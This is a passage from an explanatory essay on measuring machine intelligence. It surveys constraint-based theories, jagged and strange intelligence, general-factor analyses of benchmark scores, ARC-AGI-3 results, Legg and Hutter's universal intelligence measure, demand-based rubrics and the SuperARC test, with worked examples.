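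o1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and its scores are no guide to what current systems can decode. Later studies give some evidence about the tendency itself. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of encrypted records, every model made many mistakes with names under two of the ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so the theory would lead us to expect this, though *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates explicit instructions for a task, and its gains on shift ciphers were largest for the uncommon shifts. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, which suggests that it could follow the procedure but did not reliably use it unprompted. GPT-4o got worse.

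In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) used strings of random letters with no message to decode. They asked three small models from Google and Meta which shift had produced each string. Every shift is equally plausible for such a string, so any steady preference must come from the model. All three models had clear preferences, but these differed between models. This supports the idea that models have built-in priors, but the training task alone can't easily explain the differences, because all three models learned to predict text. Their exact data, size or later training must matter too.

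### Equal scores, different constraints

If constraints shape how a system works, two systems could get the same score and fail in different ways. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research proposal, therefore recommends measuring a system's capability separately from how far its constraints are from human ones. It proposes comparing the system with humans on senses, available actions, energy supply, time scale and memory.

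This example uses invented numbers to compare a person with a household robot and with a model in a data centre on three dimensions.

| | Household robot | Data-centre model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Experience, compared with a person's | 10 times | 100 times |
| Memory available at once | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Energy use | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

One simple measure counts the factors of ten on each dimension and combines them like the sides of a box:

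$$d_{\text{robot}} = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = 3, \qquad d_{\text{model}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 3^2 + 6^2} = 7.$$

The second number is useful only if it predicts something the score does not. Csaky expects distance from human constraints to affect how well people can interpret and work with a system, and how it fails. If that is right, the robot's 20 failures should include more of the tasks people also find hard, and a supervisor should find those failures easier to anticipate.

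In this example, the data-centre model is further from a person on all three dimensions, so it ranks as more alien whatever positive weights they are given. But if one system had a superhuman memory and the other a superhuman energy supply, the ranking would depend on the weights chosen.

Csaky also describes competence as the magnitude of a point in a space of possible intelligences, and human-likeness as the distance between two points in the same space. In ordinary geometry that would tie the two measures together, because the distance between a machine $M$ and a human $H$ can't be smaller than the difference between their magnitudes:

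$$d(M, H) \ge \big|\,\lVert M\rVert - \lVert H\rVert\,\big|.$$

A machine far more capable than people would then be unlike them by definition. It is better to keep capability and constraints on separate scales, as in the table. Csaky proposes five hypotheses and states what would count against each. One is that an agent that decides when to observe, act or think will outperform one on a fixed schedule. But none of them addresses whether distance from human constraints predicts failures, which is the claim that matters most here.

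### Prediction or hindsight

Griffiths's article mostly explains things that psychologists already knew about people, and it is easy to find explanations for known facts. The choice of three limits is not settled either. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 constraints, including curiosity and a continuous identity, and a list that long will contain a constraint to fit almost any feature.

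A more serious difficulty is that other animals have the same limits. A gazelle also has a short life, one brain and no way to copy it, but gazelles have no schools or journals. Griffiths accepts that all vertebrates share the limits and replies that he is comparing humans with machines. That is fair, but limits shared by all vertebrates can explain only part of human language and culture.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that people and AI systems both face limits on what they can compute, observe and do. A language model can take in only so much text at once and has a fixed number of layers for each token, while its developer has to pay for electricity and find enough data. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) make a good case that limited bandwidth pushes the brain towards compact codes that capture the structure of things. But they overlook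 many of the limits on AI when they contrast the brain with an AI that has virtually no restrictions on data, time, computing power or energy. They also wrote in August 2025 that AI performance was nearing a plateau because new data was running short. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons since then counts against that claim.

The best reply to these objections is to make the claim conditional, so that any system under a given constraint should develop features suited to that constraint. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow radio link, which he would expect to resemble a human mind in some ways. The conditional version can also explain why reasoning models break problems into parts, which seems to count against the simple version. A model that can do only a fixed amount of work per token benefits from solving a hard problem in pieces. *A Comparative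 Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found that divide-and-conquer was one of o1's two main patterns, and *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes o1 doing the same in mathematics.

Learning from few examples also fits this view. Language models need enormous amounts of text in training, but can then often pick up a task from one or two examples in the input. In terms of metalearning, training corresponds to evolution, and the input, which can hold only a limited number of examples, corresponds to a short lifetime.

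Imitation could also explain both habits. The training text is full of worked solutions and lessons that people wrote for readers with human limits, so a model could acquire the results of those limits without having them. Language models almost certainly acquired language this way, although Griffiths thought that machines able to copy their contents might not need it. For problem solving, researchers could help separate the two explanations by training models on the same text but allowing some of them much more computation per token. Those models should divide problems up less often if the constraint is responsible, but about as often as the others if imitation alone is.

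By late 2026 the claim about data has held up well. In Brain Inspired's *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (2026), Griffiths still says that one of the main things a theory of thought has to explain is why models need far more data than people do. As predicted, models favoured probable answers in every test described here, though less strongly after training for reasoning. The suggestion that machines might do without language and subgoals has not held for language models.

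In a 2026 interview for Preposterous Universe, Griffiths predicted more broadly that models will do well on tasks that align with their training and less well on tasks that conflict with it. To apply this prediction to a new task, a researcher has to know how the model was trained. That was fairly easy when training was nearly all next-word prediction, but developers now add reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem and seldom publish the details. As they train models on more tasks, fewer are left on which the theory predicts difficulty.

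## The view that machine intelligence fits no single scale

A model that solves competition mathematics but misspells an ordinary word is hard to rank against a person. Some researchers think no such ranking exists, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Their claim is partly philosophical, about what a single scale would have to be, and partly statistical, about whether a machine's abilities rise together. Tests on thousands of models partly contradict the statistical claim.

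### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise what they call the linear model of intelligence. This model places every intelligent being on a single line, with narrow AI, such as a chess program, below people, artificial general intelligence about level with them, and superintelligence far above. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on such a line, since plotting the growth of intelligence over time requires a single quantity on the vertical axis.

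The criticism starts with the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI need not become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. Schneider describes chatbots as "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things, far worse at others, and too broad to count as narrow AI. Engineers would have to make such a system worse at whatever it does best to give it a normal human profile of abilities. Anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive first, as a warning, could therefore fail to notice a very powerful one.

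Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that there is any single thing for the line to measure. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because goals and environments are countless, an overall score needs a list of them and a weight for each, and they argue that every choice of weights is arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, while another scores 60 in both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. The first system wins by 66 to 60 if mathematics gets 60% of the weight, but loses by 54 to 60 if mathematics gets 40%.

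As with distance from human constraints, the weights given to different abilities don't affect the ranking when one system is ahead on all of them. When each is ahead on some, the ranking can depend on the weights. A model's ranking against a person can therefore be arbitrary even if its ranking against its predecessor is not.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the single scale with a contrast between *familiar intelligence*, which resembles our own, and *strange intelligence*, which combines abilities and failures in ways we don't expect. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. Intelligence can also be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange, as in a chatbot that converses like a person but uses very different mechanisms to do it. They prefer "strange" to "savant" partly because "savant" recalls a stereotype about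 autistic people.

Given this distinction, neither one bizarre failure nor one success, such as a high score on an IQ test, shows whether a system has broad ability. Image-recognition programs sometimes mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see, and critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people don't notice. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

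This is good advice for a system nobody knows much about. But how much we can learn from one result depends on how strongly abilities correlate in that kind of system. A doctor can learn a lot by asking a patient to draw a clock, because researchers have studied what else tends to go wrong in people who can't. Similar knowledge about AI models would make single results more informative.

### Jagged by human standards

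Strange intelligence is close to what engineers call *jagged intelligence*, a term that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined in 2024. According to The Indian Express, Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others "fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which are which. In an example from the same article, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that his car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

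The strong and weak spots can be very close together. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. An average score can hide this unreliability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models with nearly equal accuracy could differ in how reliably they answered when a question was reworded.

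Karpathy's phrase "by human standards" matters because the size of the peaks and gaps in a system's abilities depends partly on the yardstick. DeepMind's profiles rank a system against people, so a person who is exactly average at everything has a flat profile by construction, and almost any other kind of mind will look jagged in comparison. If a language model were the standard, people would look jagged, since they can tie shoelaces but can't write passable prose in dozens of languages. Jaggedness is not just an illusion, since the kiwi mistake is a mistake by any standard, but its dependence on the yardstick is one reason some researchers prefer to score tasks by the demands they make.

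### Different directions

The computer scientist Togelius (2026) argues in *Complementary Intelligence* that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent harms our understanding of both, because what matters is the qualitative difference between them. For example, DeepMind's early game-playing programs reached high scores in a different way from people. They needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn an Atari game that a person can pick up in under an hour, and a slight change to the colours left them unable to play.

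Togelius pictures each kind of intelligence as a vector, an arrow with a direction as well as a length. A chess program, a language model and a person point in different directions, and progress in one direction may count for little in another. In ordinary geometry, an arrow $M$ at an angle $\theta$ to the human one reaches a distance of

$$\lVert M\rVert \cos\theta$$

in the human direction. At 60 degrees, half of the machine's length counts, and at 90 degrees none does.

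Togelius concludes that AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, has done so many times, and never will. Togelius says "never" because intelligences are treated as vectors, and no machine's vector will point in exactly the human direction. But if a person's abilities on two axes are 3 and 4, and a machine's are 10 and 5, the vectors point in clearly different directions and the machine is still better on both axes. A difference in kind therefore doesn't guarantee people a lasting advantage. Togelius also names no axes or units, and the angles would depend on both, so the vectors are only a helpful picture so far.

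Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, made a similar claim in September 2026, writing in *An Alien Mind* that the intelligence produced by scaling deep learning "is not directly comparable to human intelligence" (Pachocki, 2026). He concluded that an AI system doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He added that a system's capability gets harder to judge as it surpasses people on more axes.

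Pachocki gives no measurements to support this, and elsewhere in the essay he writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", which seems to imply a single scale. The two statements are consistent if a machine is ahead of humans in so many abilities that most reasonable weightings would put it first. His argument about danger doesn't need a scale, because a system that can break into computers threatens their owners whether or not it can also drive to a repair shop.

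### How a general factor works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains the pattern. Many later studies have confirmed the pattern. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real capacity or only a summary of many overlapping ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker where they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly with one another.

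Researchers can apply the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for five models.

| | Trivia | Mathematics | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Model C | 70 | 50 | 5 |
| Model D | 80 | 70 | 7 |
| Model E | 90 | 80 | 6 |

The correlation between two tests $x$ and $y$ compares each model's distance from the average on one with its distance from the average on the other:

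$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The averages are 70 for trivia and 60 for mathematics. Model A is 20 points below both, which adds 400 to the numerator. The total for all five models is 900, and the denominator is 1,000, so the correlation is 0.9. The correlations for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

| | Trivia | Mathematics | Video games |
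|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Video games | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Principal component analysis, the simplest way to summarise such a table, puts all the tests on a common scale and looks for the one weighted sum of them that captures the most variation. Here that sum captures 85%, compared with 33% if the three tests were unrelated. When the correlations are all fairly similar, a good approximation for $k$ tests with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ is

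$$\text{share} \approx \frac{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}{k},$$

which gives 84% in this case. Factor analysis is a close relative that first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test.

These five models have a strong general factor, and all of them are very bad at video games. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because its formula first subtracts each test's average score. A general factor shows that a model ahead of other models on one test is usually ahead on the rest, but the model may still be better at some tests than others.

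### What the studies found

Real scores have a strong common factor too. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Each configuration was a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The average correlation between the 12 benchmarks was 0.79. At that correlation, the approximation above gives the first component 81% of the variance, and it captured 79.4%. Krakauer used far fewer models and benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 on a set of reasoning tasks. The table also includes an earlier result by Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Krakauer reports it.

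| Study | Date | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | August 2026 | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | April 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | March 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | February 2026 | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because Kearns's figure is a share of the variation that the tests have in common, while Zhu, Krakauer and Haznitrama and colleagues report shares of all the variation. The samples also contain fewer distinct models than their size suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the leaderboard that Kearns used and note that many of its entries are modified copies of a few base models. Even so, every share in the table is above the usual human range.

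The results depend on the choice of tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that the main component captured only 55.2% of the variation across 12 benchmarks about the physical world. The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for counting them. Zhu finds one, but reports that Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight across 60.

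Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend. In Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, the share is close to 80%, though the benchmarks differ.

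Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turn negative after the general factor is subtracted, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is an effect of the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting, with competition mathematics still correlating with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. With only 19 models, these correlations only hint at narrower abilities beneath the general one.

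### Size, date and the general factor

A common factor need not come from a common ability. Larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better at almost everything, so two skills with nothing else in common would still correlate across models of different sizes. Statisticians can remove the effect of size $s$ from the correlation between tests 1 and 2 with the formula

$$r_{12\cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}\,r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}.$$

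If two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.55 with model size, their correlation after controlling for size is 0.48. Kearns used a related method on real scores and found the same drop in the average correlation after controlling for the number of weights in each model. Size therefore explains a good part of the agreement between tests, but most of it remains.

Kearns goes further and treats the dominant factor as little more than a stand-in for size. As evidence, he fitted a statistical model that included size and found two factors instead of one dominant factor, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But a version that left out size and assumed only that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change of curve seems to have split the factor, so the result is weak evidence about size.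 When Zhu applied a similar transformation, the main factor's share increased.

Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models now, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time cut the factor's share of common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33, so the data are compatible with no drop. In Krakauer's sample, the same kind of correction reduced the share from 90% to 77%.

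Models released over several years are like a school of children aged five to fifteen. If a researcher tested the children on spelling, arithmetic and drawing, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. The researcher would learn very little about whether a ten-year-old who draws well is also good at arithmetic. Karpathy contrasted jagged AI with the human brain, whose abilities he said improve together from birth to adulthood. AI abilities have also improved together from one generation of models to the next, so the contrast he was after is in the levels of the abilities.

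Hardy and colleagues offer a plausible compromise. They compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models, and the one that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but progress on one benchmark could accompany worse performance on another, so larger models are better overall but not at every skill.

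The strongest version of the claim that machine abilities don't rise together is therefore wrong, at least on ordinary benchmarks. A single number ranks models well. In Zhu's data, a plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in four tests of paid or agentic work, and using several factors raised this only to 81%. Even one benchmark is informative, since a correlation of 0.79 means that models' ranks on one test account for about 62% of the variation in their ranks on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against generalising from one test is too strict for comparing models.

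### One scale for models, with no place for people

The warning is much more convincing for comparisons with people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a group of AI systems and found that they had similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels of ability. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system. Planning actions and object permanence were among the weakest, although human infants understand that hidden things still exist before they can talk. If systems improve while keeping this pattern, their scores on different abilities will correlate strongly and each system will remain uneven, as in the invented table. However, how uneven they look depends on how hard the questions for each ability are.

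The study by Haznitrama and colleagues that found the strong general factor also found a difference of this kind within a single task. Participants searched a set of boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid boxes they had already ruled out. The 11 people did well, and nearly perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. On picture tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. A person and a model with equal scores on this test could therefore need different kinds of help.

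Equal totals can hide such differences. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and 36 people on skills such as judging one's own confidence, working out what others believe, and planning. The best model's total was 66.8, and a group of engineers averaged 66.7. But the highest model score beat all three human groups on only nine of the 13 skills tested in both models and people, and the median model beat them on just one. The near-equal totals also depend on how Li and colleagues averaged the skills, and another reasonable method would pull them apart.

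Factor analysis also tends to miss the most extreme cases. If every model scores close to zero on a test, or every model scores close to 100, there is almost no variation to correlate with other results. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this analysis once the leading models reach its ceiling. The widest gaps between machines and people are therefore likely to be missing from the data behind the general factor.

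### A gap that closed in eight months

People far outperformed AI models on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet released in March 2026 with the ARC Prize, a nonprofit research lab. It consists of hundreds of gamelike puzzles with no instructions, so the player has to work out what to do by trying things. The Indian Express reports that an average, untrained person can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best models scored under 1%. At the time, Chollet thought that AI had many different skills but no general intelligence.

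By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these results from the ARC Prize, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The two companies had thus closed most of the gap within eight months.

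GPT-6.2 Astra produced both results, so the 30-point difference came from how the test software presented the puzzles and handled the model's moves. Some apparent gaps in ability can therefore be caused by a poor interface between a model and its task. The adapted setup is the better measure of what the model can do with suitable support, while the standard setup better shows how it performs without special arrangements.

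The main argument that jaggedness will last is based on how models learn. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If he is right, developers can close any particular gap with enough training, but the next unfamiliar task will expose another. Pachocki adds that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. The poor evaluations that models designed for METR fit this account, because no program can check whether an evaluation is useful.

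There is also some evidence that models become more humanlike as they improve. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tasks were hard for ten models and for 11 people. The difficulty patterns of the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as one person's pattern matched another's. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. With such small samples this is only suggestive, but we would expect the opposite if greater ability always made a system less humanlike.

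Part of the disagreement comes from using "jagged" both for falling short of people at something and for being uneven. A model can stop falling short while becoming more uneven. Suppose that a typical person scores 100 on each of two open-ended scales, a model scores 30 and 120, and its successor scores 110 and 900. The successor outscores the person on both scales, but its higher score is about eight times its lower one, compared with four times for the earlier model.

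The evidence so far suggests that shortfalls are often temporary when a program can score the task, and slower to close when success is a matter of judgment. Unevenness will probably last longer, since developers have little reason to hold back a model's best skills until the others catch up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the strangeness of machine intelligence, and the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 is mild evidence against it.

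Sutskever's claim about generalisation is harder to settle with a test that developers have known about for eight months, because a high score could come from broader ability or from practice on similar puzzles. First attempts at new tasks are better evidence. If models are learning to generalise as people do, their launch-day scores should rise from one new test to the next. The leading models of March 2026 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch.

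## The view that measurement should not depend on humans

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is striking only because people can solve the puzzles. Results given as percentiles or in human working time also depend on comparison with people. Some researchers want a scale on which scores are meaningful without that comparison, just as the kelvin scale is defined without reference to body heat.

### Universal intelligence

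In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted one measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They rejected IQ for this purpose because it only scores a person relative to a larger group. Some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and each new generation would shift the average. They started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

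An agent, in this sense, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment supplies the observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Animal psychologists use food the same way because they can't explain a task to a rat. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time, but a good player eventually notices if the coins are biased and changes the guess.

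The formal measure is a weighted sum of an agent's results in all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

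The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

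Suppose there were only two environments, each a game of 20 presses on a pair of buttons, with a reward of 1/20 for each correct press. In the steady game, the left button is always correct. In the alternating game, left and right are correct in turn. If the shortest programs for them are three and five bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that always presses left gets everything in the steady game and half in the alternating one:

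$$\Upsilon = \tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{32} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.141.$$

An agent that always alternates scores 0.094. A learner that wastes one press in each game before it learns what to press has an expected value of 0.95 in both and scores 0.148. This is the highest total, although in each game some other agent does better.

Nobody can do this calculation for the full set of environments. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", which makes a practical test hard to build. Their prototype estimates the measure by running agents in randomly generated environments. This compromise is tolerable, since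 scientists estimate many quantities they can't calculate exactly.

The choice of reference machine is a worse problem, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, or in practice on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for alternating, the alternating game might take three bits and the steady game five. The two inflexible agents would then swap scores, while the learner's score would stay at 0.148.

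Changing the language can change $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could also design a language in which a one-bit program produces an environment of their choice, giving that environment half of all the available weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complained that any weighting of goals and environments is arbitrary. The complaint applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, because an arbitrary choice of language can still decide which of two agents ranks higher when neither does better in every environment.

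*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with decisions under missing data, supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. If a drug trial included only adults, for example, the simplest hypothesis would be that children respond in the same way, but the trial would give a doctor no evidence for it.

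The measure also gives little weight to the work people want from AI. The shortest program that simulates a realistic law office is surely much longer than 1,000 bits, but even at 1,000 bits the office would have a weight of only $2^{-1000}$. A machine could become an excellent lawyer with no visible change in its score, unless it also improved at simpler tasks. The formula also does not account for speed. It treats an agent as a rule that turns past observations into the next action, so a machine that needs a century for each action scores the same as one that needs a second. Two of the alleged differences between people and machines, parallelism and scalability, therefore affect the score only if they lead to better actions.

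### Rating tasks by what they demand

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent years on a more practical programme, *universal psychometrics*, which aims to test people, other animals and machines by common methods. Psychologists usually call a question hard if few people get it right. Hernández-Orallo wants to measure difficulty from the question itself, so that it stays the same whoever takes the test.

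Zhou and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, present the current version in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It consists of 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for whole benchmarks, lists most of them, including logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, verbal expression, social cognition and several fields of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o uses each rubric to assign every question a level from 0 to 5. Working out a tip might get a 1 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for natural science. A question about how a drug affects the heart might get a 4 for natural science and a 2 for logic.

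A system's ability comes from a curve of its success against the level of demand. Suppose that a model correctly answers these shares of questions in quantitative reasoning, none of which makes a heavier demand of another kind:

| Level of demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 99% | 93% | 70% | 30% | 7% |

The curve passes 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the model's ability is 3.5. These invented results follow the formula

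$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability, $d$ is the demand and $a$, about 1.7 here, sets how steeply success falls. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but it involves no human times or scores, and the 3.5 would not change if a much stronger model took the test tomorrow.

The same formula can roughly predict how a model will do on a question that is new to it. If the model's ability in natural science is 2.5 and the question about the heart has a demand level of 4, its chance of answering correctly without guessing is about 7%. Guessing among four options raises the chance of a correct answer to about 30%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also rate "unguessability". Their actual predictor, called an assessor, learns from a model's past results how to combine all the demand levels into one forecast.

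Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They report that it predicts success on individual questions well, even when the questions come from tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor. It also did better than predictors trained directly on the wording of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This is an advantage over an average score, which gives the same forecast for every question on a test. The method could also help explain why GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks but not others that took people just as long. If the tasks it failed make a particular demand, a profile of its abilities could identify that demand.

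The scales are still human-made, though not in the way a percentile is. Zhou and colleagues say their demand and ability levels are "not specific to any population", but they also want capabilities that are "meaningful for humans", because people have to understand the explanations. People wrote the rubrics, most of the headings would be familiar to a psychologist, and GPT-4o learned to judge difficulty from text written mostly for human readers.

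The approach doesn't use human scores, but its 18 demands still reflect human ideas about what makes a task difficult. That isn't necessarily a defect, because a human unit such as the foot can measure a mountain accurately. But the list of demands also determines which differences between questions the method can detect. Ratings for logic and knowledge, for example, would miss a language model's trouble with spelling, and researchers could add a scale for it only after they had noticed the failures. GPT-4o, which rates the questions, may well misjudge the demands of problems it couldn't begin to solve, and those are the problems that would separate the best systems of late 2026.

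### SuperARC

Hector Zenil of King's College London wanted to remove those ideas as well. His team published its test, SuperARC, in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil objected that the earlier ARC puzzles require a system to behave like a human, which does not necessarily show that it is intelligent. SuperARC instead tests abstraction and prediction, which it links through compression.

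Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the data can be rebuilt. Zenil regards the history of science as a history of compression. Astronomers recorded the positions of the planets for centuries, and then a few laws replaced most of the records. As a simpler example, one program could print the sequence 010101010101 digit by digit, and another could print "01" six times. Both reproduce the data, but only the second captures a pattern, from which one could guess the next digits.

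According to Nautilus, the test measures model abstraction, the prediction and generation of short sequences, and inverse problem-solving (working back from data to the process that produced them). The top of the scale is superintelligence rather than the best human performance. Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, and uses the mathematical theory of randomness to identify where it isn't, as with tosses of a fair coin, which no system can reliably predict.

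Surprisingly, newer versions of language models ranked below older ones. Zenil took this as evidence that developers are tuning their models to human-centred tests, making them look more intelligent without being so. Another possible explanation is that the test measures something less important than Zenil thinks. He designed it for the kind of intelligence that is useful in science, yet the same article opens with a ChatGPT model supplying the main idea for solving a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. An ability that declines while models get better at mathematics is unlikely to be the ability behind scientific discovery.

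Zenil answers that such systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic software that follows explicit rules. This may explain some of their success, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret, since the systems people use include that software. Zenil also said that pure language models had gone further than he expected, and that the researchers who trusted data and pattern matching now seemed to him "more right than I believed at the beginning".

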